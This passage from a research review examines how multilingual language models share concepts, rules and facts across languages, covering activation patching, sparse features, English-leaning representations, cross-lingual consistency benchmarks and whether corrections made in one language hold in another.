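When they copied the state at any of the first 12 layers, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. When they copied it at the next few layers, the model gave "limone", the Italian for lemon. After about layer 16, it gave "libro", the Italian for book. So the copied state contained the output language at an earlier layer than the word to translate.

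The "limone" result is the closest this work comes to moving an instruction. The requirement to answer in Italian replaced the one to answer in Chinese, and the rest of the task stayed the same. However, the model had inferred the language from five examples and a label in the current prompt, not from a rule set several turns earlier.

The copied state in the "libro" result might have held a specifically German version of the concept of a book, so the result doesn't prove that the concept is independent of language. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the hidden states for the same concept across several language pairs and inserted the average. The model translated better with the average than without it. If each language had its own unrelated version of the concept, the average should have been a useless mixture. The main findings also held in six other models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

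Some of that improvement may not reflect better translation. Körner and colleagues repeated the method on EuroLLM, a small European model, and found that the average changed which meaning the model chose. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" by default and as "attorney", the expected answer, after patching. Few languages use one word for both, so averaging across languages removes the avocado meaning. This weakens the claim that patching improves translation, but the model still had to be able to use the average to produce "attorney".

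A successful patch is hard to interpret because the copied state can carry several kinds of information at once. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated them by varying where the state came from. They used passages that a model handled well in one language and badly in another, and copied states from the good runs into the bad ones. These states came from the same passage, a different passage, or an average over many passages. If a state from a different passage works just as well as one from the same passage, the patch must be supplying information that is not specific to the passage.

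In Gemma 3 4B, patching did little before layer 15. By layer 16, all the copied states could switch the output to English equally well, including those from the wrong passage. The passage's content transferred one layer later. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying from the same passage gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while the other states stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. When the output was in a language other than English, the model settled on that language only around layer 24. In two other models, these changes happened in the same order but at different depths.

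This complicates the three-stage account, because a default towards English appears before the content and well before the final choice of language. The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall in which the concept and the output language entered in the opposite order to the one they found.

### Features that languages share

Patching a whole hidden state moves everything in it. To look at smaller pieces, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. These small networks break a hidden state down into a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one meaning, such as "plural noun".

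Researchers studied 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, training simple classifiers to read grammatical concepts from the models' hidden states. For each concept in each language, they identified the 32 features that most influenced the classifier. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

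Removing every feature that at least two languages shared cut the classifiers' average accuracy on Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. Changing a single feature often turned a translation from singular to plural or from present to past, but for some concepts one feature was not enough.

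Some features that strongly affected the classifier had little effect on what the model wrote. Brinkmann and colleagues describe this as a difference between knowing and saying, and it resembles the gap between recall and compliance. A model could have a feature that stands for "at most four words" in every language and still write longer items.

Features can also miss a signal that controls the output. In Qian and Scherrer's experiment, adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the hidden state switched the output to English, but no set of sparse features reproduced the effect.

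### Does sharing depend on English?

Most of these models learned mainly from English text, so their shared concepts might just be English ones. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 90% to 20%, and trained one more model on only the other four languages, in equal parts.

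A cross-layer transcoder approximates part of each layer's computation with features that can contribute to any later layer, which lets researchers trace how one feature leads to another. Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly it was active across languages:

multilingual score = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the feature's activity in each language. After scaling, a feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all of them scores 1.

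In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. The four-layer models did not show it, so this kind of sharing may need a certain depth. All of these models are very small, with at most 178 million parameters, but the result is good evidence that shared middle layers don't require English.

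In the late layers, a few features were active on a large proportion of one language's tokens. Switching off one language's set of these features and adding another's made words in the new language much more likely, though getting the exact word right usually took further changes. Dominant languages had fewer such features, which suggests that English is a default that needs little to activate it.

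That might help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 kept replying in German after users returned to English. The German history would supply a strong German signal, and the new English message would do little to weaken it. It would also fit the models that replied in Korean to mostly English sentences because of a few Korean words. But this is a guess about much larger models, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the closed ones.

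### When sharing begins

To find out when shared concepts form, Körner and colleagues examined 26 versions of EuroLLM saved during training. In one example, they averaged the states for "mill" from Spanish–English and Polish–Russian translation prompts, then inserted the average while the model translated "skirt" from Estonian to French. If the model wrote "moulin", the French for mill, the concept had carried over into a language not used to create the average.

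Such transfers worked early in training and improved later. The model did not seem to build separate concepts for each language and then merge them. For output in Chinese or Russian, states averaged over several languages worked at least as well as those from English alone.

However, patching helped most when the output was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, which had the smallest share of the training text of the three. The model could hardly translate Swahili or Welsh, since neither was in its training data. Translation improved for several less common languages in the last tenth of training, when the developers added texts aligned across many languages instead of mostly with English.

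A rule might therefore carry over well between English and Chinese but poorly into a less common language like Papiamentu/o. The experiment can't confirm this, because it tested only the translation of nouns and used a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

### A shared space that leans towards English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their main choices of meaning in a space close to English. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to the hidden states of earlier layers to show roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water" and "lake" appeared in the middle layers before the model produced "eau" and "lac". Grammatical words such as "du" didn't pass through English.

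How often this happened depended on the model. For text in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of the words from Gemma-2-27B, 69% from Mixtral-8x22B, 55% from Llama-3.1-70B and 41% from Aya-23-35B, which had trained on the most languages.

An English word in the middle layers doesn't prove that the model is translating from English. The logit lens expresses every hidden state as a word, and the English word may just be the nearest label for a shared concept. Schut and colleagues have better evidence from steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers to the hidden states to change the output. They steered models towards topics such as animals while the models wrote in Dutch, French, German or Mandarin. Patterns taken from English text generally worked better than those taken from text in the output language. If the space were neutral between languages, both should have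 worked about equally well.

Both sides could be partly right. The middle layers can share concepts between languages without English, as Harrasse and colleagues found, and still lean towards English when it dominates the training data. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) examines questions that a model answers wrongly in other languages. It replaces their hidden states with those of the English version, layer by layer, to find where an English-like state is enough to correct the answer.

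This lean towards English is partly good news for commitments, because a pattern taken from English text can control writing in French, much as an English rule would need to. The lean also suggests that rules set in English should carry over better than rules set in Spanish. GPT-5's loss of accuracy after a return to English fits that prediction, but Gemini 3 Pro had almost no such loss, and accuracy scores can't show whether a lean towards English caused GPT-5's loss.

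### Anchor Bias and what it predicts

Mixed-language questions give another way to measure the lean. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of a mixed question with those of the same question entirely in English and entirely in another language. The mixed question was either an English sentence containing Korean, as in "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" (the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice*), or a Korean sentence with the book's title in English.

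For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the question's tokens and calculated the cosine similarity between versions, which is 1 when two averages point in the same direction. Unrelated questions can also have similar hidden states, so they subtracted this background similarity, μ, and rescaled the result:

adjusted similarity = (similarity − μ) / (1 − μ)

Anchor Bias = adjusted similarity to the English version − adjusted similarity to the other version

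The score is an average over the upper half of the layers. A positive score means the mixed question is closer to its English version. The table gives averages for ten models and nine languages paired with English. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | Anchor Bias | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All English | – | 14.8 |
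| English frame, some words from the other language | +0.246 | 11.3 |
| Other language's frame, some English words | −0.320 | 8.7 |
| All in the other language | – | 6.7 |

One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored −1.011 in the third row. Without it, the average for that row would be about −0.24, so the two frames have roughly equal and opposite effects.

The frame is only part of the cause. When Park and colleagues kept the same words but changed their order, the language of the words determined whether the score was positive or negative, and the frame affected only its size. Questions with an English frame also contained more English, but the difference between frames remained in both models they checked when they compared only questions with a fairly even mix of languages.

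Mixed questions with a higher Anchor Bias tended to lose less accuracy relative to English (a correlation of 0.485). That might only be because the models perform better in English. The two single-language scores average about 10.8, and questions with an English frame scored slightly above that. Questions framed in the other language scored about two points below the average, so something besides weakness in that language seems to make them harder.

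Park and colleagues also tested whether moving the hidden states towards English would help. Their method, CANVAS, runs the question once and averages the hidden states of its English tokens in the last 30% of the layers. It then runs the question again and moves the state of each non-English token part of the way towards that average:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × English average

The strength, α, is larger when the question leans away from English. It averaged 0.45 for English frames and 0.61 for the others.

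CANVAS raised the average F1 score of all 13 models tested by 0.1 to 1.7 points, and the gain was statistically significant for 11. The mean gain was about 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 when the researchers pushed the states in a random direction. Questions with a non-English frame gained the most, at about 1.3 points. The method also helped one model when it had to answer in Korean or Spanish, so it does more than push the answer into English.

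In a test with mixed-language conversations among several people, CANVAS raised four models' accuracy by an average of 2.6 points when the conversation used two languages and 1.1 points when it used three. This test is closer to a real language switch, but the models answered multiple-choice questions about the conversation and had no standing rule to follow.

CANVAS might even harm some rules, because it replaces around half of each non-English token's state with an average of the English tokens' states. If a mixed instruction contains "cuatro", this could make the word harder to distinguish from "diez" (ten). Nobody appears to have tested this.

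### Are rules shared in the same way as concepts?

All of this evidence concerns words, grammar, facts and short answers. A rule also has to affect what the model does later, and the four-word limit requires the model to count words as it writes. A model could share the concepts FOUR and WORD across languages and still miscount in Spanish. In Mason's test of the to-do list rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied every time in English and never in Mandarin, which is a reason not to assume that a shared meaning produces the same behaviour.

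Studies of function vectors are more relevant here because they concern tasks. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that when a prompt shows a task through examples, a few attention heads carry a compact representation of that task. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Adding this representation to the hidden state in a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

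In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted function vectors from examples of translation from English into one other language. A vector from English–French examples, for instance, also made the correct translations into other languages more likely. Six to eight of the ten most important attention heads were the same whichever target language the examples used.

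But the vector lost part of the instruction. Adding it to a prompt containing the word "password" made translations in several languages more likely, so it conveyed "translate" without clearly specifying "into French". If the four-word rule lost its detail in the same way, a Spanish list might become shorter without staying within four words.

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that vectors for classifying emotions transfer between languages. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues report the result closest to the four-word rule in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026). They took a pattern from instructions such as "Be concise" and found that it could shorten answers while another pattern changed the answers' language, though less reliably at later layers.

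In each of these experiments, the researchers inserted the task or pattern while the model was processing the current prompt. No published study seems to trace a rule that a user set in one language and the model had to apply after the conversation switched to another.

### How to test a rule directly

Activation patching could test this with little change to the method in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026). That method copies a hidden state from a prompt that states a constraint into one that leaves it unstated. The patch succeeds only if it changes the model's decision on the second prompt and has little effect on a version of that prompt where the constraint no longer applies.

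For the four-word rule, the receiving conversation would be entirely in Spanish, have a neutral sentence in place of the rule, and end with the request for family values. Researchers would save the hidden states at the last token before the reply in other conversations and copy them into this one layer by layer. Those other conversations would end with Spanish questions on different topics, so that the patch couldn't just carry over a short answer.

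| Rule in the conversation that supplies the state | Expected Spanish list if the model shares the rule across languages |
|---|---|
| Four words, set in Spanish | Items of up to four words |
| Four words, set in English | Items of up to four words |
| Ten words, set in English | Items of up to ten words |
| Four words, set in English and then cancelled | No change |
| A rule about something else, set in English | No change in length |

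The ten-word rule would show whether the state carries the specific limit or only a general tendency to be brief. The cancelled rule would show whether the state carries the information that a rule is in force or only that someone mentioned one.

A simple ratio could then express how well the English rule carries over:

carry-over = (pass rate with the English state − pass rate without a patch) / (pass rate with the Spanish state − pass rate without a patch)

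Suppose that 40% of the lists stay within four words without a patch, 80% with the state from the Spanish rule, and 70% with the state from the English rule. The English state adds 30 percentage points and the Spanish state adds 40, so the carry-over is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio near 1 would mean that the English state works as well as the Spanish one, and a ratio near 0 would mean that it has almost no effect. Repeating the test with Spanish rules and English lists would show whether rules lean towards English, as topics do.

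If even the state from the Spanish rule had no effect, the model might be going back to the rule's words each time it writes a token, instead of summarising the rule before it replies. Researchers could check this by copying the states of those words into the neutral sentence. If the carry-over was high but the model still broke the rule after real language switches, the problem would probably be in how it applies the limit while writing Spanish rather than in how it represents the English rule.

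The test needs an open-weight model trained to follow instructions, which rules out EuroLLM's early versions and the untuned Gemma model that Qian and Scherrer used. DeepSeek-V3.1 would be a good candidate because its weights are public and it had the largest average loss in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But it is far larger than most of the models in these studies, so researchers would probably want to try the method on a smaller one first.

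## Does a model give the same answers in every language?

A model that says in English that a train leaves at nine, and later says in Hindi that it leaves at ten, has contradicted itself, even if nobody gave it a rule to follow. Research on cross-lingual consistency, the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages, offers only indirect evidence about such contradictions. Most studies test each language in a separate session, so they show what a model would say in Hindi if it had never answered in English.

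Those separate answers can differ a lot. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, asked Llama 3 8B, a small older model, about Mendel's laws of inheritance. The English answer explained three laws in 365 words. The Hindi answer, 85 words in translation, described only two laws, which it called the second and third, and got the science wrong.

### How to compare answers across languages

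With multiple-choice questions, researchers can simply count how often the model picks the same option in two languages:

agreement = questions with the same top answer in both languages / all questions

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this measure on 61 languages in *MUBENCH*. They machine-translated well-known English tests to make about 3.9 million items, and removed questions whose answers might change with the culture. Averaged over pairs of languages, GPT-4o's answers agreed 90.3% of the time on easy science questions, but only 66.2% of the time on a test of simple facts. Its answers in other languages agreed with its English answers more often, at 94.3% and 74.7%.

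Other researchers compare how a model ranks all the options in different languages. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Suppose a model, asked in English for the capital of Australia, ranks the options Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth.

| Hindi order | Same top answer? | Rank correlation |
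|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Perth, Melbourne, Sydney | Yes | 0.2 |
| Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth | No | 0.8 |

The second model scores higher, even though it would answer "Canberra" in English and "Sydney" in Hindi. Han and colleagues reject ranking scores for questions like this because only the first choice matters. The first choice is also what matters for a model's statements, since the user never sees the options it ranked lower.

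Open-ended answers are harder to compare. Gupta and colleagues translated each answer into English, used another model to split it into separate claims, and checked how many of them the original English answer supported. They also checked how many of the English answer's claims the translated answer supported, so that an answer couldn't score well by leaving things out. Across 30 languages, GPT-4o averaged 0.68 out of 1, with 0.73 for languages written in the Latin alphabet and 0.62 for those in Indian scripts. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32.

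Translation causes some of that loss. When the researchers translated English answers into ten other languages and back again, the results scored between 0.86 and 0.94 against the originals. But two answers a model writes separately in English would also differ, and this check doesn't measure by how much.

A model can be consistent across languages in its facts but not in its manner. Gupta and colleagues also tested whether replies to people seeking emotional support showed the same kinds of empathy in each language. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than the small model Aya Expanse 8B on information (0.64 against 0.42) but lower on the empathy test (0.60 against 0.65). A test of factual answers could therefore miss a model that, when the language changes, drops the gentle tone a developer asked for.

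### Accurate models look consistent

Two correct answers to the same question normally match, so a more accurate model will look more consistent even if it shares no knowledge between languages. In an invented example, two models answer the same four-option questions in English and Hindi. Model A is right 60% of the time in each language, and Model B 90%. For both models, a correct answer in one language doesn't make a correct answer in the other more likely, and wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options.

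| Pairs of answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 36% | 81% |
| Only one correct | 48% | 18% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Total agreement | 41.3% | 81.3% |

Model B looks twice as consistent only because it is more accurate. Han and colleagues try to adjust for accuracy by dividing agreement by the average accuracy in the two languages, but Model B would still score 0.90 and Model A 0.69. A model that guessed at random would score 1, higher than either, because its agreement and accuracy would both be 25%.

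High agreement can also come from a model that barely does the task. Gemma 3 1B had the highest agreement of any model, 86.2%, on a MuBench test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 32.7%, about what guessing among the three possible answers would achieve. It probably picked the same option for most questions, regardless of language.

In June 2026, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, published a better way to separate consistency from accuracy. It compares a baseline with a new method of getting answers:

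1. Sort every pair of answers into three groups, according to whether both, one or neither is correct.
2. Find how often the baseline's answers agree within each group.
3. Apply those rates to the new method's mix of groups. The result is the agreement to expect if only accuracy had changed.
4. Subtract this from the agreement the new method actually achieved.

expected agreement = Σ (baseline's agreement rate in a group × new method's share of pairs in that group)

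With Model A as the baseline and Model B as the new method, the three agreement rates are 100%, 0% and 33.3%. The expected agreement is 81% + 0% + 0.3%, or 81.3%. Model B's actual agreement is also 81.3%, so the comparison correctly shows no gain beyond accuracy.

Diskind and colleagues tested a model on factual questions in 13 languages. When the model answered directly in the language of the question, its answers agreed across languages 49.8% of the time. When it worked through each question in all 13 languages and gave the most common answer, agreement rose to 74.1%. Accuracy alone would produce 68.1% agreement, so it explains 18.3 percentage points of the increase and leaves 6.0 unexplained.

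Most of those 6 points probably come from matching wrong answers, because two correct answers should agree anyway and a correct answer should rarely agree with a wrong one. Taking a vote across the same 13 languages would produce the same mistake whichever language the user wrote in. A model that says in both English and Hindi that a train leaves at ten has still kept its statement, even if the train leaves at nine.

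Questions with no correct answer avoid the problem. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to vote on the same Swiss proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8% and Mistral on 50.0%. GPT-5.4 voted yes 46% to 48% of the time, so it wasn't just giving the same answer to every proposal. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

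### Facts that only one language covers

A model might give the same answer in two languages because it learned the fact separately in each. To test whether knowledge carries over between languages, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLEKTIC* from facts that probably appeared in a model's training data in only one language. They chose articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt. They wrote 384 questions from these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages, for a total of 4,608 items.

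The ECLeKTic benchmark has two scores. The overall score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly both in the article's language and in the language being tested. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the article's language that the model also answers correctly in the tested language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. GPT-4o scored 38.8% overall and 67.0% on transfer.

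Transfer was much easier between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's scores ranged from 23.5% on questions about Portuguese facts asked in Japanese to 100% on German facts asked in Indonesian, though only 16 questions covered German facts. The design also assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is rare in that language elsewhere online, which won't always be true.

Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

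| Help in the prompt | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3 |
| A general hint to use knowledge from another language | 64.4 |
| The name of the article's language | 70.0 |
| The title of the article | 75.8 |
| The text of the article, in its own language | 96.0 |

The last row is the most encouraging evidence that commitments carry over between languages. The model had little trouble reading a fact in one language and stating it in another. In a conversation, its earlier English answer is in its input, much as the article was here.

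Models can often produce facts that a direct question doesn't bring out. Diskind and colleagues asked a model in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had earned a law degree. The model wrongly named the University of Buenos Aires when it worked in English. When it could choose its working language, it used Spanish and correctly answered La Plata. Across the ECLeKTic benchmark, telling the model to consider where a fact came from before choosing a language raised accuracy from 38.4% to 53.1%.

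Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, compared 20 models on ECLeKTic and two other benchmarks and found that newer models are clearly better at carrying abilities over between languages. However, they show that the transfer score also rises when a model becomes more reliable in the original language. For example, a model that answered every question correctly half the time in every language would have a transfer score of 50%, even though changing the language did no harm.

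Their alternative is to ask each question ten times in each language and fit a straight line:

success rate in the other languages = m × success rate in the original language

A slope (m) of 1 means that nothing is lost between languages. The larger of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models had a higher transfer score than the smaller one, 61% against 53.5%, but both had a slope of about 0.82. The larger model had learned more facts but transferred about the same fraction of them between languages.

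Some disagreement between languages is just random variation. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked models many factual questions, ten times each, such as when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. In Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the right year, 1992. In other languages its answers varied widely but centred on about the same year. The researchers estimate that for around 90% of questions in the ECLeKTic benchmark, the average answer in the other languages was indistinguishable from the average in the original language.

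That 90% may be too high, because it comes from averaging the answers from all 11 other languages, which could hide a consistent error in Hebrew alone. Still, a single mismatch between English and Hindi is weak evidence that a model has a settled Hindi answer, since it might also have given two different answers if asked twice in Hindi.

### Where answers diverge inside the model

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) looked for where in the model answers stop being consistent across languages. They took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced "Paris" with its name in one of 52 other languages, and compared the model's five most likely next words with those for the all-English version. They repeated the comparison at every layer using a version of the logit lens.

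They found a bottleneck at different depths in different models. In Llama 3.2 1B, consistency fell steadily through the layers when the name was in Arabic or Tamil. In Llama 3.1 8B, consistency recovered from the middle layers onwards, then fell again in the last layer. In two older kinds of model, the gap between similar and dissimilar languages narrowed at a certain layer and later widened.

A late drop would fit the account in which middle layers share meanings between languages and the last layers produce the words. The measure might also explain part of the drop, because the researchers compared predictions from the model's whole vocabulary, so the Arabic word for "France" would count as disagreeing with the English one.

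Ai and colleagues also tried to repair the bottleneck by copying activity from the all-English statement into four or five layers. This helped only the smaller of the Llama models and only the larger versions of the two older kinds of model. Developers can't fix every model at the same single layer. The prompts had no earlier context, so the study can't show whether a previous answer would get past the bottleneck.

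### Should the answers match?

A difference between languages is not always a fault, but all of these measures treat it as one. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives the example of whether to tip at a restaurant, where people would usually answer yes in English and no in Japanese.

The disagreement is sharpest in medicine. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, September 2026) describes two camps. One holds that medical facts don't depend on language, so a model that gives different advice in Hindi and English is making a dangerous error. Its researchers typically translate a medical test and keep the original answers.

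Others argue that the right advice can depend on local circumstances. For example, osteoporosis guidelines in the United States and German-speaking countries differ in how doctors estimate fracture risk. A chatbot's dietary advice for women in India lost points on a benchmark because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two positions. On average across the countries, 61% of language-technology researchers and 54% of medical professionals wanted the same answer in every language, compared with 19% of anthropologists. Among medical professionals, support ranged from 65% in Germany to 43% in the United States. When the researchers put the question to 11 language models playing medical professionals, support was 84% when they asked in English and 69% when they asked in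 German.

The survey forced people to choose between two incomplete options. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid or a patient in Buenos Aires. Which local guidelines apply depends on where the patient is, and language is only a rough clue to that. Tipping customs also depend on the place, and someone asking in English may be about to eat in Tokyo. So both camps could accept that an answer should vary with the place, but not with the language once the model knows the place.

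*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) takes this view of users who have told the model who they are. If the language of a question then overrides that information, the paper counts it as a failure to follow instructions. Standing rules work in the same way:

| Rule set in English | Later question in Japanese | Answer that keeps the rule |
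|---|---|---|
| Keep every list item to four words | What should I see in Kyoto? | Short items |
| I live in Chicago, so give advice for there | Should I tip at restaurants? | Yes |
| Follow local customs wherever I'm eating | Should I tip at this restaurant in Kyoto? | No |
| Use German medical guidelines | How do doctors assess osteoporosis? | The German method, explained in Japanese |

The two answers about tipping differ, but neither depends on the question being in Japanese. If the user hasn't said where they are, the model can only guess, so it would often do better to ask or mention both customs.

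### From separate sessions to one conversation

Consistency scores are a poor test of whether a model follows rules. Gupta and colleagues' measure would give a low score to two lists of family values with no items in common, even if both kept to a limit of four words per item. Two lists that broke that limit would still score high if their items matched perfectly.

The scores are more relevant to whether a model will keep its own statements, but they come from separate sessions, where the model can't see its earlier answer. With that answer in its input, a model might repeat it in Hindi even if it would have answered differently in a new session. The ECLeKTic result when the prompt included the article suggests that models could do this easily. But that article supplied a fact the model often couldn't recall in the other language, while an earlier answer might conflict with a different one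 that the model strongly favours in Hindi.

A model also shouldn't repeat a mistake just to be consistent. If it said in English that a train leaves at nine, then realises in Hindi that it leaves at ten, it should acknowledge the mistake and give the right time. A simple agreement score would count that correction as a failure, just as it would if the model had changed the time without comment.

Asking a model the same question in separate English and Hindi sessions is most useful for choosing what to ask when the language changes mid-conversation. If the model gives nine o'clock in both sessions, getting nine again after a switch doesn't show whether its earlier answer had any effect. A better question is one it usually answers with nine in English and ten in Hindi. If it gives nine in English and then nine in Hindi within one conversation, the first answer probably influenced the second.

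## Does a correction made in one language hold in the others?

If a user corrects a model in English and then asks a question in Hindi, whether the correction still holds depends partly on where it is stored. It may just be part of the conversation. A memory feature may have saved it as a note, which software finds in a later session and adds to the prompt. Or a developer may have written it into the model's weights as a knowledge edit, which suits public facts, such as who the new prime minister is, better than personal details, such as the day of someone's meeting.

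Most of the published evidence concerns knowledge edits. No known study has a user correct a model in one language, switch to another and then ask about the corrected fact. The models tested on MTM-Bench nearly always picked the latest of several values, but the old and new values were in the same text and language. The closest experiments put a correction in one language directly above a question in another.

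### Corrections in the prompt

In *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Haddow and Birch (2023) tried several ways of correcting the same model, Llama 2 7B. For each of 743 facts, they replaced the true answer with a false one, such as Munich instead of Bonn as the birthplace of Henning Löhlein. The unedited model gave the new answers less than 2% of the time, so if an edited model answered "Munich", the answer almost certainly came from the correction.

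The table shows how often the model gave the new answer after an English correction. ROME edits the model's weights. The next column gives results with the correction in the prompt, along with 16 worked examples in English. The last two columns are for ReMaKE, the researchers' own system, which searches a store of corrections and adds the matching one to the prompt, either alone or with 16 examples in both languages.

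| Language of the question | Weight edit (%) | Prompt, English examples (%) | Store, no examples (%) | Store, bilingual examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.9 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| German | 16.0 | 51.5 | 64.9 | 81.7 |
| Spanish | 12.3 | 36.5 | 52.6 | 68.1 |
| Russian | 0.1 | 3.9 | 27.7 | 62.6 |
| Thai | 0.1 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 32.4 |
| Chinese | 1.2 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 54.8 |

A correction in the prompt worked better than a weight edit in every language, but it was still much less accurate outside English. Much of that drop probably came from trouble writing the answer rather than understanding the correction. The score counted only exact matches with a machine-translated answer, so "Munich" in Latin letters would be marked wrong if the expected answer was "Мюнхен". In Russian, the model scored 19.8% when ReMaKE's examples were all in English and 62.6% with the same corrections and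 bilingual examples.

*BMIKE-53* (Nie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also tested corrections in prompts, across 53 languages. It found worse results in languages with non-Latin scripts, partly because of language confusion.

The results in the opposite direction fit this explanation. With bilingual examples, the model scored higher for all 11 languages when the correction was in the other language and the question was in English than when the languages were swapped. It scored 86.4% with a Spanish correction and an English question, and 68.1% with an English correction and a Spanish question. If an internal bias towards English makes English corrections easier for the model to apply, the difficulty of answering in Spanish outweighed that advantage here.

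The model was much worse at working out what followed from a correction. For example, if Löhlein was born in Munich, the German state of birth must be Bavaria. Even when the correction and the question were both in English, the model got at most 34.6% of such questions right, and with a German question it got at most 18.3%. In *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing*, Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of multi-step questions and also found significant gaps between English and cross-lingual performance.

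Llama 2 7B is an old model, and this version wasn't trained to follow instructions. Newer models are probably much better at this. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, nearly always carried a fact from an article in its prompt into another language. But that test didn't require it to abandon an answer it had already given, as a user's correction would.

### Corrections saved for later

A saved note can fail because the software doesn't find it or because the model doesn't use it properly. ReMaKE's search matched more than 90% of questions with the right correction in every language. But it searched only a few hundred short entries, and it was less accurate on questions about a consequence of the correction.

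Searching also helped by keeping irrelevant corrections out of the prompt. When every prompt contained a correction and examples, only 5.7% of the model's answers to unrelated German questions stayed the same. ReMaKE added nothing to the prompt when it found no match, and 99.6% of those answers stayed the same.

Evidence on real memory products is scarcer. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (Kim, 2026) reports a company's tests of its own closed memory engine. The engine searched 300 photographs using descriptions in 14 languages, and the right photograph was among its first five results 91.4% of the time on average, but 64% of the time in Telugu and 53% in Swahili. Adding English captions to the photographs lowered the success rate in the other 13 languages by an average of 11.4 points.

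Although photographs aren't corrections, the same problem could affect a store of notes that mixes English with other languages. The search method also matters. When Kim tested a word-matching search on an artificial collection, it found nothing in 54 of 70 combinations of stored language and query language. A memory feature that searched this way would usually miss an English note about a meeting when the user asked about it in Hindi.

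Some failures that look like a weakness in one language are ordinary software faults. One missing setting in the Wontopos engine lowered accuracy on short Korean queries by 37 points and had no effect on nine other languages. For two weeks, the company believed the problem was a built-in limit of one of the engine's components.

A note's language can still affect the answer after the software has found the note. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) gave research agents English questions along with all the evidence they needed, and found that every agent did worse when that evidence had been translated into other languages. Finding the evidence was a larger problem than using it. With translated documents, supplying the evidence directly raised accuracy by roughly 65 to 75 points.

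*MLAIRE* (2026), which evaluates multilingual search, found that models answered non-English questions less accurately, and were less likely to reply in the user's language, when the relevant passage was in English than when it was in the language of the question. A memory feature might therefore work better if it translated a note into the user's language before adding it to the prompt, as long as the translation keeps the corrected detail intact.

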